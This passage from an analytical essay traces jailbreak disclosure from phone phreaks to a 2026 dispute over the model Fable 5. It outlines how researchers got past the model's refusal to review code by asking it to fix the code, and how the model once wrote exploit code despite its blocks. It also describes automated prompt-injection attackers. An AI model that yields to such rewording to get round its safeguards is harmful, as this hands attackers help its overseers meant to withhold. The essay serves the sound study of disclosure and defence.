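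The formal order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including US residents and Anthropic employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026) was running a script to detect when Fable 5 stopped working, and lost access at 9:59 pm Eastern time. Anthropic's older models stayed online.

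### What the Amazon researchers did

Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who had started Microsoft's bug bounties and now runs Luta Security. She described the experiment in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws, as well as new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to fix the code, and Fable 5 complied. The researchers took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

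Moussouris argued that these were ordinary defensive requests. Programmers need to fix a flaw, explain why the fix matters and check that it works. She thought no AI developer could block such requests without making a model worse at defence, while attackers could use foreign or openly released models, which US export controls do not cover. She joked about making T-shirts with the researchers' request on the front and "this shirt is a munition" on the back, a reference to the 1990s, when the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and protesters wore shirts printed with encryption code.

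CyberScoop reported that Moussouris and dozens of other cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable". She said her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so the letter shows how much they valued the model but adds little evidence about the jailbreak. Moussouris had read the report, and she told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). But Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer, and for several days the public had to rely on her description and the company's.

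Moussouris denied that the researchers had bypassed a guardrail. Yet Fable 5 refused to look for flaws in the code, then dealt with them when the researchers rephrased the request. That fits the usual definition of a jailbreak, even if the second request was innocent. A caption in *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) comes closer to this view, describing her as finding the jailbreak easy but believing that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

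Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case, Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Moussouris's post does not mention this detail, though the code may have been one of the scripts she described, since people often test a repair by trying the attack it should prevent. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

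These tests are good evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere, but they do not show that the safeguards worked as intended. Anthropic said in the detailed rules it published after the relaunch that it blocks Fable 5 from writing exploits automatically, and the Amazon researchers had got the model to write one.

### Two ways of judging severity

The government's public case relied heavily on who had reported the problem. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* quotes David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, as writing that the jailbreak came from "a highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused". A partner's credibility is a good reason to read its report quickly, but it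 is little evidence of how much harm the jailbreak could do.

Anthropic called the finding a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It said that if the government applied the same standard to every developer, nearly all new releases would stop, because all new models have jailbreaks of this kind.

An official gave Axios a better argument for acting, saying that the administration did not consider other models a national security threat because they had not reached the level of Mythos. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards. On this view, any gap in the safeguards is alarming, even if researchers have so far used it only for minor tasks. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models could not rule out someone developing the technique into something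 worse.

Even so, the order was poorly suited to that danger. It covered foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries, but not American criminals, who lost access only because Anthropic could not tell American users from foreign ones. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether national security was the real motive, given the administration's open hostility to Anthropic. Whatever the motive, officials and the company were measuring different things, much as BellSouth and Neidorf's defenders were when they argued over the value of a document about the 911 system.

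### How Fable 5 came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US companies and federal agencies, which Fortune (2026) put at more than 100. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Someone familiar with the events complained to Axios that the government had created "a de-facto licensing regime", and Lutnick's use of the word "approve" supports that complaint.

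While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company admits that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which Opus 4.8 then handles instead. Moussouris had predicted this in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, where she argued that the people most in need of help would get a weaker model because most would never qualify for Mythos. Neither she nor Anthropic says how many requests the change affects, so it is hard to judge how much it hinders defenders. Anthropic had already described the blocked behaviour as routine defensive work, so the new classifier probably did more to reassure the government than to stop attackers.

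### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Developers and governments had no agreed way to grade a jailbreak when the dispute began. Anthropic has since drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale for cybersecurity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it.

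Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output that matches or greatly speeds up the work of an expert.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of target or attack it works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn it into a working attack.
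- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the reviewers stop there and assign level 0. Otherwise, the sum of the scores gives the level, which the reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to block the technique.

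Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw discovered in 2021 in Log4j, a component that many Java programs use to log their activity. If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been above zero, so reviewers would have also scored the other axes. They could then have raised the result because so many organisations used the software. If someone jailbroke a model today and got the same answer, the capability gain would be zero because every security scanner already detects the flaw, and the jailbreak would be at level 0.

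This rule favours Anthropic in the case of Amazon's report. If weaker models can do everything the researchers got from Fable 5, the capability gain is zero and it does not matter how easy the technique was. Anthropic wrote the draft after making that argument to the government, so a reader might suspect that it chose the rule to suit its case. The rule is still sensible, since blocking one model achieves little if attackers can use ten others. A drawback is that when any company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of other companies' models are rated less severe.

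The rule also depends on what the finder tried. The Amazon researchers tested code with known or planted flaws, which was safe but revealed little about whether the technique would uncover unknown ones. A reviewer who scored only the reported results could miss a greater danger. Anthropic or an independent tester would need to try the technique on harder targets before deciding that the capability gain was zero.

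The discoverability axis bears most directly on jailbreakers' habit of publishing. Public techniques get the full score and confidential ones get zero, so the same jailbreak counts as more severe if its finder posts it on X than if they report it privately. This is reasonable as a measure of risk, but it could encourage people who want to boast of a "critical" jailbreak to publish it, since publishing would bring it closer to that label. Any bounty that paid by severity would need to ignore this axis to avoid paying discreet finders less.

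Anthropic gives the maximum discoverability score to jailbreaks so easy to find that they are effectively public. Asking a model to fix code may well be one of them, even though the researchers' report was confidential.

Leaked system prompts, such as the one Pliny posted in June, do not count. Anthropic says it does not regard such leaks as cybersecurity risks or try to prevent them, and that it publishes its system prompts itself. A leaked prompt may still impress other jailbreakers, but it no longer proves that someone has defeated a safeguard Anthropic cares about.

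### The CNAS proposal

Ben Hayum, a researcher at CNAS, published a different proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It also has four axes, which overlap with Anthropic's.

| What reviewers would ask | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is what the jailbreak unlocks? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
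| How much work is it to turn into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| Does it work in long conversations and agent tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How easily can other people get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth is a useful addition, because a jailbreak that works for one answer is much less helpful to an attacker than one that lasts through hours of work by an AI agent. CNAS gives no formula for combining the axes and is more concerned with who would do the grading. Hayum wants the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, to run a permanent process for receiving reports, reproducing each jailbreak, trying it on other companies' models and matching the response to the risk. Responses could range from a patch to identity checks on users to cutting off public access.

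Under that process, officials would have run the comparison with weaker models before issuing an order, instead of leaving Anthropic to do it afterwards. It would also have taken the grading away from a company with a commercial interest in a low score. But the agencies would decide when the public could learn about a jailbreak, which many finders would dislike. Defenders of full disclosure on Bugtraq objected to waiting for vendors, and people who distrust the government might object even more to waiting for the National Security Agency.

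### A new place to report jailbreaks

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of the model. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes its terms. Anyone can submit a report without signing a nondisclosure agreement. Finders can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. The programme pays nothing. It is coordinated disclosure, roughly as software companies practised it before bug bounties.

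Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological and nuclear jailbreaks is much more restrictive. Finders must be accepted into it first, and they need Anthropic's consent to discuss a jailbreak, even one that has been fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the two programmes differ because the government pressured Anthropic over cybersecurity, not because one risk is worse. The timing supports them, but there is also a reason for more caution with weapons, since nobody can protect people against a poison the way a software company can repair a flaw that a jailbroken model finds.

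Other developers offer less to people who find jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Even Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers before release, reports that companies dispute how serious his findings are and decide alone when to act on them.

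Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house, much like the central body that Longpre and colleagues had wanted. It would also grade jailbreaks, alert governments and let finders publish with credit after a limited delay. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, an early tool of this kind that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have an interest in stronger outside testing because they work in that field, but their proposal would give jailbreakers public credit and a date after which they could speak, neither of which the weapons bounties offer.

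### Pliny waits

On 24 July, Pliny said that they had a universal jailbreak but would withhold it for a disclosure period because they feared "more model bans". Six weeks earlier, they had announced their Fable 5 results within about a day of the model's release. The recall happened between the two announcements, and Pliny's stated reason suggests that it influenced their decision to wait.

The choice was partly consistent with Pliny's past. In the Latent Space interview of December 2025, they had already accepted that developers could delay the release of jailbreak data. Pliny still got some attention by announcing the jailbreak, though nobody else could check the claim.

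Pliny's reasoning also fits poorly with what happened in June, when a private report by Amazon caused a ban and Pliny's own public post about Fable 5 did not. Keeping a prompt off X would stop strangers from using it and might keep it out of the news, but it would not protect a model if somebody privately showed the jailbreak to officials. The clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want would routinely notify the government. A jailbreaker whose main worry is losing access to models might therefore prefer to tell only the developer, or nobody.

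Fear of a ban is also different from fear of misuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attacks. Preventing such misuse is a reason to withhold a jailbreak whatever the government's policy is. Someone worried about bans has less reason to wait if the government stops imposing them, or if the jailbreak affects an open model that nobody can recall.

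It is unclear whether Pliny published the method when the disclosure period ended or whether a developer had fixed the flaw by December. It is also unclear whether Pliny told the developer about the flaw, so it is hard to call the decision coordinated disclosure.

There is little sign that other jailbreakers changed their habits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August that many still chose to post their findings on X because nondisclosure agreements left them few good alternatives. Pliny's July decision looks more like one prominent jailbreaker's tactical choice than a new norm, since Pliny had a lot to lose if governments began withdrawing models whenever someone broke them. It could still influence others, because thousands of people follow Pliny's work. Better evidence of a new norm would be jailbreakers criticising one another for publishing too soon, as hackers on the old bulletin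 boards did when someone announced a tutorial that might get a system closed.

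## What the cases share, where they differ and what they predict

From the phone phreaks to the people who broke Claude Fable 5, those who found the flaws have gained their status mostly from one another. The system owners' responses have varied much more.

| Case | Finders | Who awarded status | How findings spread | Owner's response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone phreaks | Students, engineers, blind teenagers | Other phreaks | Shared phone lines, then newsletters | Monitoring, arrests, new switches | Blue boxes gradually stopped working |
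| Computer underground | Young people with modems | Board operators and other hackers | Bulletin boards and *Phrack* | Calls to the police, a few jobs | Raids and the failed Neidorf prosecution |
| Game crackers | Teenage boys in groups | Rival groups | Disks by post, copy parties | Copy protection, police raids | The demoscene, alongside continued piracy |
| Security researchers | Hackers, administrators, consultants | Peers, later employers and the press | Bugtraq and conferences | Denials and lawsuits, then jobs and bounties | Routine payment for reports |
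| iPhone and console jailbreakers | Hobbyist programmers | Users and other jailbreakers | Free tools | Patches, a job and bounties from Apple, a lawsuit from Sony | Fewer free tools |
| First ChatGPT jailbreakers | Students, professionals, curious users | Reddit and Twitter users | Screenshots and copied prompts | Retraining, few replies | Prompt websites |
| Pliny and other performers | Self-taught specialists | Followers, later the press | Posts on X and Discord | Patches, some paid work | Closer ties to security firms |
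| Contest and bounty entrants | Anyone, or vetted testers | Judges, often the developer's own | Public data or confidential reports | Prizes, often with secrecy terms | Few winners, a quarrel over data |
| Fable 5 | Amazon researchers, and Pliny separately | Followers, in Pliny's case only | A private report and posts on X | A dispute over severity, a new classifier | An 18-day government restriction |

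Michigan Bell hired a hacker in the 1980s and Sony sued one in 2011, so owners did not move steadily from hostility to cooperation. Contests did change who judges the people who find flaws, because a developer that sets the questions and checks the answers decides who has succeeded. The Amazon researchers fit the pattern worst, because they gained no public reputation from breaking Fable 5 and the model's owner bore the penalty.

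### How much did jailbreakers inherit?

People and institutions from computer security brought several customs into AI, nearly all of them about how to handle a flaw once someone has found it. HackerOne ran a bounty for the Pentagon before it ran any for Anthropic. Katie Moussouris started Microsoft's bounties, advised on the Pentagon's, and in 2026 reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5. CERT/CC, which had handled software flaws for decades, published a warning about jailbreaks.

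The idea of severity scores came from software security more recently. Software companies grade flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic cited as the kind of agreed standard that jailbreaks lacked. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a similar rating for jailbreaks in November 2026, with criteria much like those in Anthropic's draft.

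The evidence for this route is good, but the route explains the behaviour of developers and professional testers better than that of hobbyists. The jailbreakers themselves have only scattered links to it, such as the penetration tester whom Inie and colleagues interviewed and the security professionals in BT6.

Jailbreakers borrowed mainly vocabulary from hackers, such as "jailbreak", "injection" and Pliny's "pwned". Their use of handles is weaker evidence of borrowing than it appears, because Reddit, Discord and X let everybody post under a pseudonym, whatever the topic.

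Similar circumstances explain the play, racing and open sharing at least as well as any hacker tradition does. The novices Yu and colleagues recruited reinvented familiar jailbreaks without seeing examples. A lawyer from Melbourne performed best in the first contest run by Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

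If circumstances produce the behaviour, it should fade when they change, and there is some sign that it does. Gray Swan's contest began in September 2024 with chatbots, and clever entrants could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. Its targets now include AI agents that browse the web and act for their users. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking these agents takes much more technical skill, and that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. The contest's Discord channel still has about 15,000 members, but he thought it would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep them. Fredrikson's company recruits testers, so he has a reason to call them scarce. Still, the work became harder over those two years, while hacker culture did not disappear.

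Circumstances can't be the whole explanation, because spammers faced similar ones and behaved differently. Inie and colleagues mention that spammers got past an automated filter with little technical knowledge by disguising forbidden words. Attempts took little effort and each new filter was a new puzzle, yet spammers are not known for publishing their tricks for recognition. They wanted the money from getting messages through, and publicity would have helped the filters' designers.

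Open sharing therefore seems to need people who care more about beating the system than about what it protects, and an audience that admires them for it. Hacker culture may have supplied some of that admiration. By April 2023, Burrell was describing jailbreaking in the press as playful hacker behaviour, but it is unclear how many jailbreakers knew of that description or cared about it.

### Famous cases are a biased sample

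Finders who boasted are easier to trace than those who kept quiet, so nine famous cases would make finders seem to like publicity even if most avoided it. Such a sample would also exaggerate how much jailbreakers resemble earlier hackers, because a writer looking for precedents is more likely to pick phone phreaks than spammers.

This bias barely affects claims that something happened. Apple's hiring of Allegra is enough to establish that a company hired a jailbreaker. But the table can't show what share of finders published, reported or sold their discoveries, or whether that share has changed. It is also a poor guide to whether hiring or prosecuting people works, because finders who quietly gave up after a threatening letter are missing from it.

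Complete records from a single programme help a little. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) analyses 957 flaws that 487 people reported to Google's main bounty programme and its cloud offshoot in 2023 and 2024. These people are a much broader group than the few dozen named in histories of hacking, but the records leave out everyone who published a flaw or sold it elsewhere.

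### A simple model of the finder's choice

Suppose a finder already has a working jailbreak and must decide what to do with it. Keeping it quiet is worth nothing. The other choices are worth:

- **Publishing:** *R − L*, where *R* is the value of the reputation gained and *L* is the expected cost of legal trouble.
- **Reporting:** *pB + C*, where *p* is the chance that the developer accepts the report, *B* is the payment and *C* is the value of public credit.
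- **Selling:** *S − K*, where *S* is the price and *K* is the expected cost of being caught or cheated.

The finder publishes the jailbreak, reports it to the developer or sells it to a criminal, depending on which is worth most. The figures in this example are invented. Publishing earns a reputation worth $4,000, but the legal risk costs $500. Credit for a report is worth $1,000. A criminal would pay $6,000, but the risk of dealing with one costs $5,000. If there is a bounty, it pays $20,000, and the finder thinks there is a 15% chance that the developer will accept the report.

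| Situation | Publish | Report | Sell | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bounty | $3,500 | $1,000 | $1,000 | Publish |
| Bounty | $3,500 | $4,000 | $1,000 | Report |
| Bounty with a gag clause | $3,500 | $3,000 | $1,000 | Publish |
| Bounty and a threat of prosecution | −$1,000 | −$500 | $1,000 | Sell |
| The same threat, but a safe harbour for reports | −$1,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | Report |

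The gag clause forbids the finder to discuss the jailbreak, so it removes the $1,000 of credit. The threat adds $4,500 to the expected cost of publishing or reporting, since either would bring the finder to the company's attention. It adds nothing to the cost of selling, assuming the sale was already secret and illegal. A finder who would never deal with criminals would keep quiet in response.

In this example, the finder prefers reporting to publishing when *p* is above (*R − L − C*)/*B*, or 12.5%. The gag clause raises this threshold to 17.5%. The developer would have to raise the bounty to more than $23,333 to make up for the clause without accepting more reports. Even if no rule changed, the finder might lower the estimate of *p* to 10% after hearing that reports went unanswered, and publishing would again be the better choice.

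In practice, finders can sometimes report first and publish later, which gets them the payment and much of the reputation. 0DIN, Mozilla's jailbreak bounty program, works this way. In August 2026 it published a low-severity jailbreak of three Claude models, almost a year after disclosure, and credited the finder by name (0DIN, 2026).

The model also leaves out the fun of finding a flaw, which seems to matter more than money to many people. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that entrants to the February 2025 challenge had more than 300,000 chats, so the $55,000 in prizes came to about 18 cents per chat. In an older survey of bounty hunters, described in Dark Reading's *You Break It, They Buy It*, respondents named challenge, learning and fun more often than money.

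People who find a flaw have already had the fun of finding it by the time they decide what to do with it. Enjoyment helps explain why they look for flaws, and payment and risk help explain what they do next. This may be why finders have described much the same motives since the 1960s, even though their discoveries now end up in very different places.

### Five predictions and how to test them

The model and the nine cases suggest several predictions. The same cases can't confirm those predictions, so testing them requires other evidence, preferably from the next few years.

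Trivial jailbreaks will probably stay public, because nobody pays for them and posting them carries little risk. This prediction would be wrong if hobbyists began selling them to one another, or stopped posting them while models remained easy to trick.

Some dangerous jailbreaks may stay public too. FAR.AI, the testing nonprofit that Gleave runs, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get each of four models to reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. A criminal has little reason to pay thousands of dollars for a jailbreak that costs $300 to find. The price of a jailbreak therefore depends on how hard it is to replace as well as how much harm it could do.

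Valuable jailbreaks should increasingly go private as rewards rise. Google's bounty gives this some support. In July 2024 the company raised its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues estimate that doubling the average payment brought in only about 20% more flaws overall, but the increase was much larger for the most valuable ones. Google received reports of about six flaws in its most sensitive systems in the 18 months before the raise and about 20 in the six months after. Experienced hunters shifted to these systems, and a few very productive newcomers joined them.

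Those are small numbers, and Google also launched a separate bounty for its cloud services that October, which may have drawn some of the extra reports. The study also can't show that the hunters would otherwise have published what they found. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since raised its top reward to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws. That reward is far above the $25,000 it offered for a universal jailbreak in 2025.

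A recent iPhone exploit is evidence against the prediction. In June 2026, security researchers at Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, which uses a hardware flaw in the phone's start-up code (TechSpot, *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years*, 2026). A lawsuit then accused a researcher of stealing valuable trade secrets, and a judge ordered the exploit offline (Chawake, *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline*, 2026). Someone evidently considered the exploit worth owning, but Paradigm Shift had already released it for free.

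The prediction would be wrong if universal jailbreaks of the best-protected models kept appearing on X at the same rate after a large increase in rewards. A drop in public jailbreaks would not confirm it, because better defences would have the same effect. Programmes that publish their reports after a delay could provide clearer evidence, since those reports show how many jailbreaks were circulating privately in the meantime.

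Threats should discourage people from reporting flaws more than from looking for them. A person who takes apart a phone at home can stay unnoticed until they contact the manufacturer, so a threat mostly discourages them from making contact. The nearest evidence is about companies that are hard to reach, not companies that threaten people. One in four of the hunters in the survey that Dark Reading covered had found a flaw but kept it to themselves because the company had no channel for reports.

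The prediction is less certain for chatbots, because the developer can see the attempts. After Pliny's claim about Fable 5, Anthropic reviewed recent use of its models and said it found no sign that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards, SecurityWeek reported. A developer that closes a jailbreaker's account stops that person from finding jailbreaks as well as reporting them, at least until they open another account. Threats should therefore have the predicted effect mainly on people who attack models they have downloaded. A developer could test this for its own chatbot by comparing the number of attempts in its logs with the number of reports it received, before and after stricter enforcement of its rules. If both fell by the same proportion, the prediction would be wrong for that chatbot.

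Companies will probably hire some of the leading finders. Gray Swan already invites its best contestants to do paid testing. A few hires would be enough to confirm that prediction, so a stricter one is that contest winners will go into AI security more often than equally qualified people who never entered. If they don't, companies are probably hiring them for their other qualifications. Even if they do, hiring them may do little to reduce the number of public jailbreaks, as Apple found after it hired Allegra.

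Secrecy terms should deter finders motivated by ideology. Pliny refused to compete for Anthropic's money without a promise to release the data, but he is only one person. BT6 would accept secrecy in return for access to new technology. A fair test would offer similar people the same task and pay, with a nondisclosure agreement for half of them and a promise of later publication for the rest. The prediction would fail if known advocates of openness signed up equally often for both versions. Comparing Gray Swan's public and private contests would not be a fair test, because the private ones admit only vetted people and sometimes use models without guardrails.

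### Where the comparison with earlier hacking breaks down

Jailbreaking differs from ordinary bug hunting in how much a report is worth to the company. A software company that pays for a bug report can usually fix the bug permanently. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and says software flaws are easier to find and patch.

A developer that buys a jailbreak can therefore train its model against it, but a reworded version may appear the following month, and the finder might be paid again for reporting it. In this respect the phreaks are a better precedent than the bounty hunters, because AT&T also spent years containing a flaw it could not remove. Being unable to remove the flaw may matter less in practice. CNAS points out that developers can still make jailbreaks very difficult to find, and rare jailbreaks are a smaller problem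 than common ones.

Governments have also begun to respond differently. BellSouth's complaint led prosecutors to charge Neidorf, the publisher, whereas Amazon's report led the US government to restrict the model itself. Finders who like using the best models could therefore lose access to them by reporting what they find. The phreaks never faced this risk, because nobody would have shut down the telephone network over a blue box. Pliny has already cited fear of further bans as a reason to wait.

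Telling only the developer may not avoid that consequence. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to let officials test the new safeguards independently. Someone who finds a serious jailbreak and distrusts the government now has a reason not to report it to Anthropic, even if the company pays well and allows publication. But an agreed severity scale might make another sudden ban less likely. There has been only one such order, too few to tell whether officials will issue them regularly.

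### When AI systems look for jailbreaks

Earlier finders used computers but still had to think of the attacks themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT‑Red, an AI system that does much of this work (OpenAI, *GPT‑Red*, 2026). The company trained it against a group of defending models, rewarding GPT‑Red when an attack succeeded and the defenders when they resisted and finished their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT‑Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

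OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on scenarios from an earlier contest that it had not been trained on. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, and human testers succeeded in 13%. The attacks were prompt injections, so the result may not apply equally to jailbreaks. But the automated technique for finding jailbreaks that CNAS describes was already in use. The UK AI Security Institute had developed it that February.

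A large gap in success rates between GPT-Red and human attackers doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than the most skilled jailbreakers. As *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains, the many beginners in open contests lower the average human score, and an automated attacker often makes far more attempts. Developers may not care whether GPT-Red is better if it can run all night.

Nobody appears to have counted what share of new jailbreaks people find without AI. The distinction between jailbreaks found with and without AI is also becoming less useful, since Pliny used several AI agents to attack Fable 5. The evidence from 2026 suggests that automated systems now do much of the repetitive searching, while people still choose what to attack and devise some of the less obvious methods. Companies still pay people for this work. In October 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection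 AI sponsored Gray Swan's largest contest up to then, with $300,000 in prizes.

Software bounties hint at what may happen to human jailbreakers. Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, said in an interview (Zorz, 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*) that payments to researchers were 26% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. She expected routine flaws to earn less as automated tools found more of them. In HackerOne's survey, 68% of researchers said that AI had pushed them towards more complex flaws with higher rewards. Sprague's business depends on human hackers, so her optimism about them is unsurprising, but the rise in payments suggests that demand for their work has not collapsed.

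In the model of the finder's choice, automation lowers the value of a routine jailbreak. Such a jailbreak will impress fewer people, and a developer is more likely to reject the report because its own system has already found the flaw. Keeping a jailbreak secret also becomes a worse investment if the developer's AI can rediscover it at any time, so its owner has more reason to sell or use it quickly. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which draws on research with economists and policy researchers from MIT and Harvard, argued well before GPT-Red that better tools for finding flaws would deplete attackers' private stocks of them more efficiently than higher bounties would.

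OpenAI says it keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases, so hobbyists cannot use it. The company used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which fails against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That figure probably overstates the model's resistance to other attacks, since the model trained against GPT-Red. Even so, a beginner trying for an evening is much less likely to break the newest model than Walker was in December 2022.

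Beginners still have easier targets, including older models and games like Gandalf. Gray Swan has added practice challenges and certificates for newcomers, and Fredrikson thinks a student from a nontechnical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. Jailbreaking by hand could also survive as a pastime after developers stop learning much from it. Demo makers still write for the Commodore 64, though any modern computer could easily produce the same pictures.
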